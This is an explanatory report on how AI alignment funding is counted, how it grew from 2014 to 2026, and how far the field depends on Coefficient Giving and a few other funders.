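# Whether funding for AI alignment has changed the economics of AI research

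## What the claim means and how alignment funding is counted

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend. Philanthropists, AI companies and governments all fund it. In the mid-2010s they spent a few million dollars a year in total. In 2026 the largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, was alone on track to commit more than $1 billion to alignment and related work, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures.

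Growth on that scale might suggest that alignment funding has changed the economics of AI research, meaning who pays for the research, what researchers study, and what their labour and computing cost. Judging that claim requires knowing how the funding is counted, because people define alignment differently and totals for the same funder in the same year can differ by a quarter or more.

### Where alignment stops

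AI safety includes alignment, as well as tests for dangerous abilities, security, misuse and policy, and most funding figures cover the whole field. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, rather than safer.

The proper scope of AI safety is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines an AI safety project as one that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The paper argues that many safety researchers would probably accept this definition but use a narrower one in practice. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally last updated in January 2025, uses a narrower definition that covers only research on risks from advanced AI and leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on the labour market.

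The boundaries of alignment are also unclear, and the word's meaning varies between subfields, a problem that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) separates "forward" alignment, which works through training and design, from "backward" alignment, which uses monitoring, adversarial testing and governance to limit harm from systems that remain imperfectly aligned. The distinction affects funding totals. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that pioneered work on AI control, a form of backward alignment. A count limited to forward alignment would leave out whatever part of that money pays for control research.

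The training that turns a language model into a chatbot is even harder to classify. After its initial training, a model predicts how a text continues, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It fits the definition of alignment almost word for word, because it makes a system do what its users intend, but it also makes a product that people will pay for.

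*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) lists RLHF among the mechanisms for aligning AI with human values, and the funding *Overview* counts it as an OpenAI contribution to safety. Other tests give less clear answers. If projects are classified by their aim, the same experiment is safety research in one team and product development in another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) instead classifies research by the kind of evidence it provides. Mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research must show what nobody can make it do. By that standard, a finding that RLHF makes answers more helpful is a capabilities result, while a finding that the trained model still refuses dangerous requests under hostile prompting is an alignment result.

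Measurements give this separation some support. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents (models that act through software tools), reports that how well an agent uses its tools is largely separate from how readily it obeys malicious instructions planted in its inputs. Safety training also reduced this vulnerability by more than general improvement would predict. But the separation is only partial. People cannot make good use of a system they cannot control, so unsolved alignment problems may hold capabilities back, a possibility raised in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Work that solves such a problem counts as both alignment and capabilities work.

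The choice can change the total substantially. The funding *Overview* estimated that four companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture) contributed about $32 million a year. The estimate is based on safety teams of 5 to 40 people per company and a cost of $300,000 to $600,000 per employee. If 50 other engineers at these companies worked on RLHF, counting them as safety staff at $600,000 each would add $30 million and nearly double the total, with no change in actual spending.

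### The claim as an argument

Written out in steps, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Funding for alignment has grown.
2. It is large beside other spending on AI research.
3. It has changed something that would otherwise have been different.
4. Therefore alignment funding has reshaped the economics of AI research.

Growth is the easiest premise to check, but it proves little alone, because a field can grow a hundredfold from almost nothing and still be tiny. Whether alignment funding is large depends on what it is compared with. It is far smaller than AI companies' capital expenditure (capex), which goes mainly on data centres and chips, but looks larger next to academic grants or research salaries. Funding also doesn't have to be large to affect the economics of research, because a modest sum can matter a great deal if it arrives early or in a narrow market.

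Whether the claim holds therefore depends mostly on the counterfactual, what would have happened without the funding. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 that the funder made in 2019 to a student side project, which became the training programme MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and by its own account more than 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Some of this might have happened without the grant. The programme admits only 4–7% of applicants, and people that able and interested might well have entered the field anyway. Another donor might also have paid for the programme.

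The number of researchers could also rise along with funding even if the money did not draw them in. According to the same letter, better AI models had made experimental safety research more tractable by early 2025, which would attract both researchers and donors.

### Five senses of "reshaped"

The conclusion is too vague to test until "reshaped" has a definite meaning. It can have at least five:

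- Share of spending: alignment takes a larger fraction of all the money spent on AI research than it would have done.
- Number of people employed: more people work on alignment than would have without the money.
- Choice of research subjects: AI researchers, including those whom no alignment funder pays, study different questions.
- Price of labour and compute: the money has moved researchers' pay, or the cost of the processing power they need to train, run and study models.
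- Which companies exist: some AI companies owe their founding or survival to alignment money, or to people and ideas that it supported.

Alignment's share of AI research spending can fall even as the field employs more people. Suppose alignment spending rises from $100 million to $1 billion while all other spending on AI research rises from $10 billion to $200 billion. Alignment's share falls by half, from about 1% to about 0.5%, but the field can still hire several times as many people as before.

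Prices, including researchers' pay, need not change when employment does. Coefficient Giving's chief executive acknowledges in a letter that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies. If those companies set the going rate, alignment grants have to match it, and a rise in nonprofit pay would then be an effect of the AI boom on alignment funding, the reverse of what the claim asserts. Research subjects can also change without any change in pay, for instance if academics take up a question because funded researchers have shown that it yields results. A company's existence may depend on one early investment too small to show up in any measure of funding share.

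### Promises, payments and unlisted grants

Each of these tests needs figures, and the figures mix commitments with disbursements. A commitment is money promised in a given year, often for several years ahead, while a disbursement is money paid out in that year.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has promised far more than it has paid out. It has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its name for reducing the risks of AI, without a stated timetable, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). The $40.5 million went to more than 200 organisations. The foundation signs grant agreements before it pays the money. By late September 2026 it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to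 press reporting cited in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of the field's funders from Manifund, an online platform for public grant proposals. It is not known how much of this money will go to alignment, and as of 1 November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants.

Multi-year grants make annual totals jump. Besides the Redwood money, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. If grants are counted in full in the year they are committed, the two awards add about $138 million to that year's total. If they are spread evenly over their terms, they add about $58 million in the first year. Multi-year grants also explain much of the swing in Open Philanthropy's older yearly figures. The 2021 figure, for example, includes $11 million for five years of work at CHAI,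 an academic research centre.

Other grants are missing from public lists, at least for a time. When Manifund compiled its November bulletin, Coefficient Giving's list for its main AI fund showed 75 grants for 2026, worth $240.6 million. The list did not include the Redwood grant, $160 million for Resolution (a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving), or $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Those three grants total at least $240 million, about as much as everything on the list.

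Manifund's grants database, Trace, recorded $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at its launch in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*, and $3.5 billion by November. The total includes guesses for funders that publish nothing, and AI software assigns most of the labels that determine which grants count as AI safety, as Manifund warns. For one pooled fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace shows $47 million but itemises only 9% of it. A total like this can rise because of better record-keeping as well as new funding.

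### One funder, one year, several totals

For example, these choices change the total reported for Coefficient Giving's AI giving in 2025. Sources give three different totals for its AI work as a whole and a narrower one for technical research.

| Total for 2025 | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $157m | Technical AI safety research only; more than 200 grants | Coefficient Giving |
| $324.3m | The public list of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund; 189 grants | Manifund |
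| $351m | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| $409.3m | The list above for the AI fund, plus $85.0m from the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund; 232 grants | Manifund |

The $351 million covers three named kinds of work, yet it exceeds the total on the public list for the whole AI fund. Technical research alone accounts for more than 200 grants, but the fund's list has 189. Unlisted grants would explain both gaps, as would fieldbuilding grants (for training, events and career support, for instance) listed on another fund's page.

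The highest total depends on how one counts that other fund. *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, Coefficient Giving's page for the fund, describes its purpose as supporting work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. The money goes to academic research, career support, and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement, which tries to steer donations and careers to where they do the most good. Much of this work bears on AI, but some of it concerns pandemics or no specific risk. Adding all $85.0 million therefore probably overstates the AI total, and leaving it all out understates it. The $85.0 million figure is also subject to revision. It was $97.0 million two weeks before 1 October 2026, and Manifund infers that grants get new dates or categories after publication.

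Of the four figures, the $157 million comes closest to alignment in the strict sense. The funder's AI category has long been broader. Open Philanthropy described it as technical, strategic and policy work, and efforts to bring more people into the field. The choice of category affects both the total and its apparent growth. Between 2024 and 2025, funding for technical research more than tripled from $46 million, while funding for the wider group of technical safety, security and fieldbuilding roughly doubled from $168 million.

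### Counting the same dollar twice

Double counting is another error, and it can happen through regranting, in which one funder gives money to an organisation that then grants it to others. BlueDot Impact began as a training organisation for people who want to work on AI safety. Good Ventures records a grant to it of $25,649,888 over three years for general support, which Open Philanthropy recommended in 2025. BlueDot also makes grants for AI safety and biosecurity, and by 1 November 2026 it had given $9.15 million in 1,276 awards. Adding the two funders' figures gives $34.8 million, but some of that may be the same money counted twice.

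The amount counted twice is hard to determine, because general support can also pay for courses and salaries, and BlueDot has other donors. The overlap could be anywhere from nothing to the full $9.15 million that BlueDot awarded. BlueDot's chief executive puts the total it has raised at $71 million. If its awards drew on all its donors in proportion, about 36% of them, or $3.3 million, would be money from this grant counted twice. The grant falls in 2025 and nearly all of BlueDot's awards in 2026, so the duplication shows up only when the years are added together.

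Funding can appear to grow when only the administrator of the grants has changed. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its career transition grants programme to BlueDot, with money to support it. An award that Coefficient once made directly can now appear twice in the records, in Coefficient's grant to BlueDot and in BlueDot's grant to the individual.

The usual remedy is to subtract transfers between funders. The funding *Overview* did this for the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants and drew about half its money from Open Philanthropy, by subtracting those transfers from Open Philanthropy's total. Manifund leaves such overlaps in its bulletin and warns readers about them, because they should not much alter the overall picture. That is reasonable for dollar totals, since Manifund expects BlueDot to give about $11 million in 2026, compared with $1 billion from Coefficient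 Giving. Overlaps affect grant counts far more, because BlueDot's awards, most of which average about $3,000, outnumber those on the 2026 list of Coefficient's AI fund by about seventeen to one.

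## How philanthropic funding grew from 2014 to 2026

In 2014 two small institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, did almost all the work in AI safety. Together they spent $1.75 million that year, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Boston, to run a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial, as Galef (2015) announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*.

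### What Musk's gift paid for

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) reported that most of the money was meant for technical research on AI and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI planned to spend about $6 million on a first round of grants, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Almost 300 teams applied, and FLI chose 37 of them to share about $7 million over three years (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners are…*). FLI's press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), called the programme the first of its kind.

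The average award was about $190,000, or $63,000 a year. A research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge received $1.5 million, a fifth of the total, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Another team received $136,000 to study how people could keep control of AI weapons. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), one project aimed to teach AI systems to learn what people prefer from their body language, and another to build a system that explains its decisions. Only some of this was alignment research, such as the project on learning preferences. Weapons policy belongs to the wider field of AI safety.

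Some awards were very small. AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course and effects of AI, received $49,310 for a year's work. Together with an earlier $8,700 grant, this paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

### The first estimates, 2014 to 2017

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, estimated that the field's spending roughly doubled each year, from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. It forecast a further 60% increase, to $10.5 million, for 2017.

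The study covers organisations that explicitly work to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It leaves out related work in mainstream computer science, such as research on software verification. Its figures are meant to count money when the work takes place, rather than when a funder announces a grant.

That choice affects when Musk's gift is counted. University administrations take months to pass money on, so the study assumes that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their grants in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. On this schedule, the $7 million round paid for about $2.6 million of work in 2016, equal to nearly four-fifths of the field's growth that year. The study also warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when these grants and some of the Oxford institute's academic grants would end.

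Some of the growth was not philanthropic, because the totals include safety researchers at AI companies, at a rough cost of $300,000 each. Google DeepMind probably had three or four at the end of 2016, which would cost around $1 million a year. Several key researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from nonprofits and universities. According to the study, such a move could raise a person's recorded cost about tenfold without a matching rise in output.

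The 2017 figure is the least certain of the four. The study calls its forecast a very loose guess, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by Stephen McAleese, later cited the study's 2017 total as about $9 million. With the lower figure, average growth from 2014 to 2017 falls from 82% to 73% a year, so the trend changes little.

### Counts from grant records

Later estimates rely more on funders' published grants. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated 2020 spending on reducing AI risk at $10 million to $50 million. Both figures appear in the funding *Overview*.

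Ord's range is wide enough to fit either a sharp fall in funding from 2019 or a modest rise, so it is little evidence of which happened. The apparent fourfold rise between 2017 and 2019 is also partly due to a change of method, because the Centre for Effective Altruism would have spread multi-year grants over the years they covered.

McAleese added up grants from the main AI safety funds and found that the annual total had risen by about $13 million a year on average. He considers his totals conservative because his chart mostly omits smaller funds, academic grants, individual donations and company spending. For 2023, he estimated that three funders gave about $80 million for AI safety: about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn) and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund.

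When funding rises by the same dollar amount each year, its percentage growth slows. An extra $13 million more than doubles the funding of a field that spends $10 million, but adds 16% if the field already spends $80 million. McAleese's average increase fits the other estimates for this period fairly well, as it would bring funding from $40 million in 2019 to $92 million in 2023.

### Why the 2021 cryptocurrency gift is left out

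In 2021 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, nearly twice the $336 million that, by McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety since 2017. McAleese left the donation off his chart and noted only that it was enormous, but he included smaller cryptocurrency gifts of about $15 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $25 million to FLI.

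There is good reason to exclude this gift, because it added to the assets of FLI, which makes grants and runs its own programmes, while the rest of his series mainly records grants to people and organisations that do the work. FLI could spend the money over many years and on many subjects. Its 2025 grants totalled $7.08 million, according to Manifund, including $1 million for HITRECORD, a media company. At that rate the gift would last more than 90 years, though FLI also funds its own programmes.

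Including the gift to FLI would also distort the trend. Funding for 2021 would exceed the roughly $570 million that Manifund's figures give for all major funders in 2025, and the series would then show a sharp drop in 2022 unrelated to the amount of research under way. FLI's grants belong in the series when FLI makes them, and including the gift too would count the same money twice.

### Coefficient Giving's figures since 2024

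Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. Its commitments grew by a factor of 2.1 in 2025. If 2026 ends as expected, they will have grown by a factor of at least 2.8 that year and about sixfold over the two years.

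Much of the acceleration came in August 2026, when Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. If the 2026 total is $1 billion, the other eleven months average $59 million, about double the 2025 monthly average of $29 million. Without August, funding would still have doubled, but it would not have grown faster than it did in 2025.

Funding for technical research grew fastest in 2025, rising from 27% to 45% of the total. The remainder, mostly for security and fieldbuilding, rose from $122 million to $194 million. Coefficient Giving attributes the increase in technical research funding partly to a detailed call for proposals and a quicker approval process, after what its chief executive, Alexander Berger, calls a slow start.

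These totals measure commitments, so spending on research should rise later and more smoothly. If grantees spent each year's commitments evenly over that year and the next, spending would be about $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026. It would still grow by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.8 for commitments.

The new figures should not be used to extend McAleese's series, because his totals combine several funders and these cover only one. The categories also differ, so neither of Coefficient's 2024 figures is comparable with his $46 million for Open Philanthropy in 2023. Using Coefficient's $168 million would make funding appear to have grown 3.7 times in a year, while using the $46 million from its technical team alone would show no growth.

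Extending McAleese's method to 2026 would be even more misleading. The public list of grants from Coefficient's main AI fund is incomplete, so a count made from it on 1 November 2026 would show a fall of a quarter from 2025, although Coefficient says its commitments almost tripled in 2026. Even with the three large missing grants added, the list would total less than half of what Coefficient expects to commit.

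### Why Coefficient sped up

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for moving faster. The first is that many experts now expect transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale) sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking says she also expects it sooner than she did, because of progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of frontier AI companies and her daily use of the technology. If little time is left for research, money is worth more spent now than later.

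The other reason is to prepare for new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a group that grows in 2026 can make better use of a large donation in 2028. Coefficient has encouraged its grantees to propose bigger budgets, including more for computing and salaries. It has also simplified approval, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the main investigator. More than half of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

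Berger told the news site Semafor that he expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public (TNW, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe made a similar estimate by valuing the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion and assuming that 10% would be paid out each year. Her estimate covers giving to every cause, and nobody knows what share AI safety will receive.

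Coefficient's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, also want to spend faster on everything. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributes the increase in overall giving mainly to their wishes, as their foundation has long preferred a quicker pace. GiveWell recommends global health charities, and Coefficient has committed $1 billion to its recommendations for 2026. Biosecurity grants have grown at a similar rate to AI grants, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026. Worries about AI probably explain why AI grants have grown so much, but some of the increase would be likely anyway because the donors are enlarging the whole budget.

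In March 2026, Berger warned in his letter that the funder's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because creating new organisations takes a lot of staff time for each dollar granted. Six months later, the total was on course to nearly triple.

### Steady growth or a sudden jump

To grow exponentially from $1.75 million in 2014 to $1 billion in 2026, funding would have to multiply by about 1.7 every year, doubling roughly every 16 months. The table compares the estimates with that path. Its rows don't all measure the same thing, so only large differences mean much.

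| Year | Estimate | Steady growth would give | What the estimate covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | $1.75m | Spending on existential risk from AI, including some by companies | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2015 | $3.28m | $3.0m | As for 2014 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2016 | $6.56m | $5.0m | As for 2014 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2017 | $10.5m (forecast) | $8.6m | As for 2014 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
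| 2019 | $40m | $25m | Effective altruism spending on AI safety | 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | $10m–50m | $42m | Spending on reducing AI risk | Toby Ord |
| 2023 | about $80m | $205m | AI safety grants from three funds | *Overview* |
| 2024 | $168m | $347m | One funder's commitments | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351m | $589m | One funder's commitments | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | over $1bn (expected) | $1bn | One funder's commitments | Coefficient Giving |

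Philanthropic funding grew quickly from a tiny base until about 2019, slowly until about 2023, and quickly again from 2024. It grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year from 2014 to 2017, roughly 1.2 from 2019 to 2023, and 2.4 from 2024 to 2026. On a chart with a linear scale, the early growth is hard to see because it added less than $10 million in three years, and the last two years look like a sudden jump.

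The slow growth in the middle period is the least certain part of this account because it depends on the 2019 estimate. If the true figure for 2019 was $25 million, funding still grew only 30% a year until 2023. If spending in 2020 was $10 million, Ord's lower bound, it doubled every year from 2020 to 2023 but had not grown between 2017 and 2020, so the slow period came earlier. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 also held back growth in these years.

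The evidence for the recent acceleration is stronger. It appears in one funder's figures, which use the same categories each year, and it far exceeds the older trend. If the three funds' total had kept growing by $13 million a year after 2023, it would have reached only about $120 million by 2026.

Manifund lists seven funders besides Coefficient with figures for both 2025 and 2026, and their combined giving is expected to rise from about $160 million to $440 million. Nearly half of the 2026 total is a $200 million target from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and has since removed the target from its website. Without Longview, the total is still expected to grow by a factor of about 2.4.

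However, some of that growth comes from the same donor, Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Moskovitz joined its main 2026 round as a second funder and supplied $29 million, which was almost all of that year's increase. Tallinn supplied $34 million, about as much as the fund recommended in all of 2025.

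### The latest figures and the new donors

On 30 November 2026, Coefficient pledged another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2027 and 2028. TNW had reported in September that Coefficient regarded its $1 billion for 2026 as a one-off surge. The new pledge suggests that Coefficient's faster spending will last beyond 2026, but the announcement doesn't include an updated total for its AI funding or the amount that will go to AI safety.

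Grants can lag far behind commitments. In the same announcement, Reid reports that by the end of November Coefficient had funded about $373 million of grants on GiveWell's recommendation, compared with the $1 billion committed for the year. If AI safety grants follow a similar pattern, researchers will receive much of the 2026 money in later years.

The expected new donors had contributed little by then. Anthropic has listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The increase in 2026 therefore came mostly from donors with older fortunes, who gave more partly in anticipation of the new money.

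Those new fortunes could also shrink. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that frontier AI companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted cited an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI, in which case a crash would reduce funding from existing donors as well as new ones.

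## Who the funders are and how far the field depends on one of them

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money that the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, based on figures in Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026. Its share should fall to about 54% in 2026, even though its giving has more than doubled, because the other funders together expect to increase theirs faster. Few of the 2026 amounts are for grants already made, so the table's last column gives the basis for each.

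| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate; in June the foundation was finalising more than $130m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A planned maximum, including work outside AI |
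| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | A target; more than $60m raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
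| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about $10m | A pledge of €50m over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Roughly what its predecessor had left when it closed |
| **Total** | **about $566m** | **about $1.85bn** | |
| **Coefficient's share** | **72%** | **54%** | |

The fall in Coefficient's share depends heavily on the forecasts for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, which are among the least certain. The forecast for Longview was $350 million in an earlier edition of the bulletin, but Manifund later lowered it to $200 million. With the higher figure, Coefficient's share would be 50%. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2026 and Longview gave only as much as in 2025, the share would be 68%, barely lower than the year before.

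Other corrections have smaller effects. Using Coefficient's own total for 2025, $351 million, would put its share that year at 69%. The 2026 share would rise by less than one percentage point if the count excluded BlueDot's grants, all of which Coefficient may have paid for, and the few million dollars that smaller funders pass to one another.

Although the table lists thirteen funders, funding in 2025 was as concentrated as if it had come from 1.8 funders of equal size. The equivalent number for 2026 is 3.0. Each number is one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares, a sum economists often use to measure concentration.

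Some of the other rows also include money from Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of SFF's 2026 round and about $5 million for Lightcone Commons. Coefficient also advises other donors, who gave more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice*. If nearly all of Coefficient's AI money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, the couple account for about 56% of the 2026 total.

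Individual organisations depend on Coefficient to different degrees. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says it secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). Redwood Research received $36.6 million from Coefficient alone in November 2025, before the award of more than $70 million in 2026. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

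### How the funders choose grants

Coefficient's staff find most grants through their own research. A grantmaker investigates an organisation, sometimes after encouraging it to propose something larger, and then seeks a colleague's approval. The process can be fast. Coefficient approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. The process also gives a few people a lot of influence. Coefficient has 43 grantmaking staff on AI-focused teams, so $1 billion is about $23 million each. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, according to the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. In September 2023, Coefficient had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety.

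SFF uses part-time recommenders, twelve of them in 2026, to judge applications instead of permanent grantmaking staff of this kind. Each recommender states how valuable additional money would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. Software then allocates the budget in small amounts, giving each one to the applicant for whom the recommender considers more money most valuable at that point. The donors decide how much weight each recommender gets. A project can therefore win money if one recommender is enthusiastic, even if the others are indifferent.

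The outcome of an SFF round is hard to predict. SFF divided its 2026 round into three tracks and expected the Freedom track to distribute $2–4 million, but that track distributed $31 million and became the largest of the three. The company that runs the process acknowledged that it had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators recommended had not gone forward. It now consults a panel of outside organisations on disputed grants, though the panel cannot veto them.

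Longview mainly advises wealthy people. Its staff design a giving strategy and recommend grants, but the donor usually makes the final decision. Longview offers this service to people who give at least $1 million a year, and its private funds accept donors who give more than $100,000. An organisation that Coefficient has rejected may find a donor through Longview, but there is no open call for applications.

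Manifund uses open regranting. Applicants post proposals in public, and donors can fund a project directly or give a budget to a regrantor, an individual who alone decides how to spend it. Manifund can pay within days. By 1 November 2026, it had given $7.05 million to about 167 projects that year, an average of $42,000. Larger organisations can't rely on grants of this size, but the grants can cover a new researcher's first few months.

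Having several methods reduces the risk that one person's mistake will block a good project. But some people have roles at more than one funder, so the field has fewer independent judgements than funders. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons.

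### The FTX Future Fund

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund is the clearest case of a large donor disappearing. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed the fund. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million that year. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, for AI safety, biosecurity and other causes. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November. The fund's staff resigned, and many grantees never received the money they were promised.

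Grantees that had already been paid could also lose the money, because bankruptcy administrators can try to recover what a failed company paid out in the preceding months or years and share it among creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that then housed several effective altruism organisations, agreed to return about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Other grantees had to decide whether to spend money that they might later have to repay.

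The loss of expected money was larger than the loss of grants already made. The effective altruism movement had expected several hundred million dollars a year more, across all its causes, than it then received. By September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund reported a shortfall of $450,000 a month. Two other small funders had received about 600 and 500 applications and could fund only a small fraction of them.

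FTX's collapse caused only part of this shortage. Open Philanthropy was also switching its support for the Long-Term Future Fund from direct grants to matching other people's donations, up to $3.5 million. The number of researchers competing for money had grown too. And a high volume of applications doesn't show how many good ones went unfunded. Still, the collapse removed a major alternative to Open Philanthropy just as demand was rising, leaving the field more dependent on a single funder.

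### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

A donor can also withdraw while it still has plenty of money. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that finances most of Coefficient's grants, decided to stop funding several categories of work, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and research on whether digital minds could have moral status. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, also lost a major source of income. The donors were concerned more about their limited time and the damage to their reputation from defending unusual grants than about the sums involved.

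The decision did not affect most technical alignment research. But it showed the power of the couple who supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, since staff could think a project worth funding and still be unable to pay for it. An organisation in an affected category had to find a new donor, however well it had performed.

Some of the affected work found other support. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, lists the welfare of AI systems among its interests, and Longview has had a private fund for digital minds. Moskovitz later contributed to Lightcone Commons, announced by Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure. Outside evaluators recommend its grants, so Moskovitz can support a wider range of projects without having his own staff choose each one.

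These replacements were possible because the categories were small. A general cut at Coefficient would be much harder to make up for. If it halved its expected giving for 2026, the other twelve funders in the table would have to increase theirs by 59% to cover the difference. Multi-year grants would delay the effect on organisations like Redwood, which could continue on money already awarded, but new organisations would have no earlier grants to draw on.

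### Pledges that did not become grants

Smaller funders have not always been a reliable alternative. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, twice what Schmidt Sciences gave in 2025. Manifund reports that this giving seems not to have materialised and that the figure has disappeared from the foundation's website.

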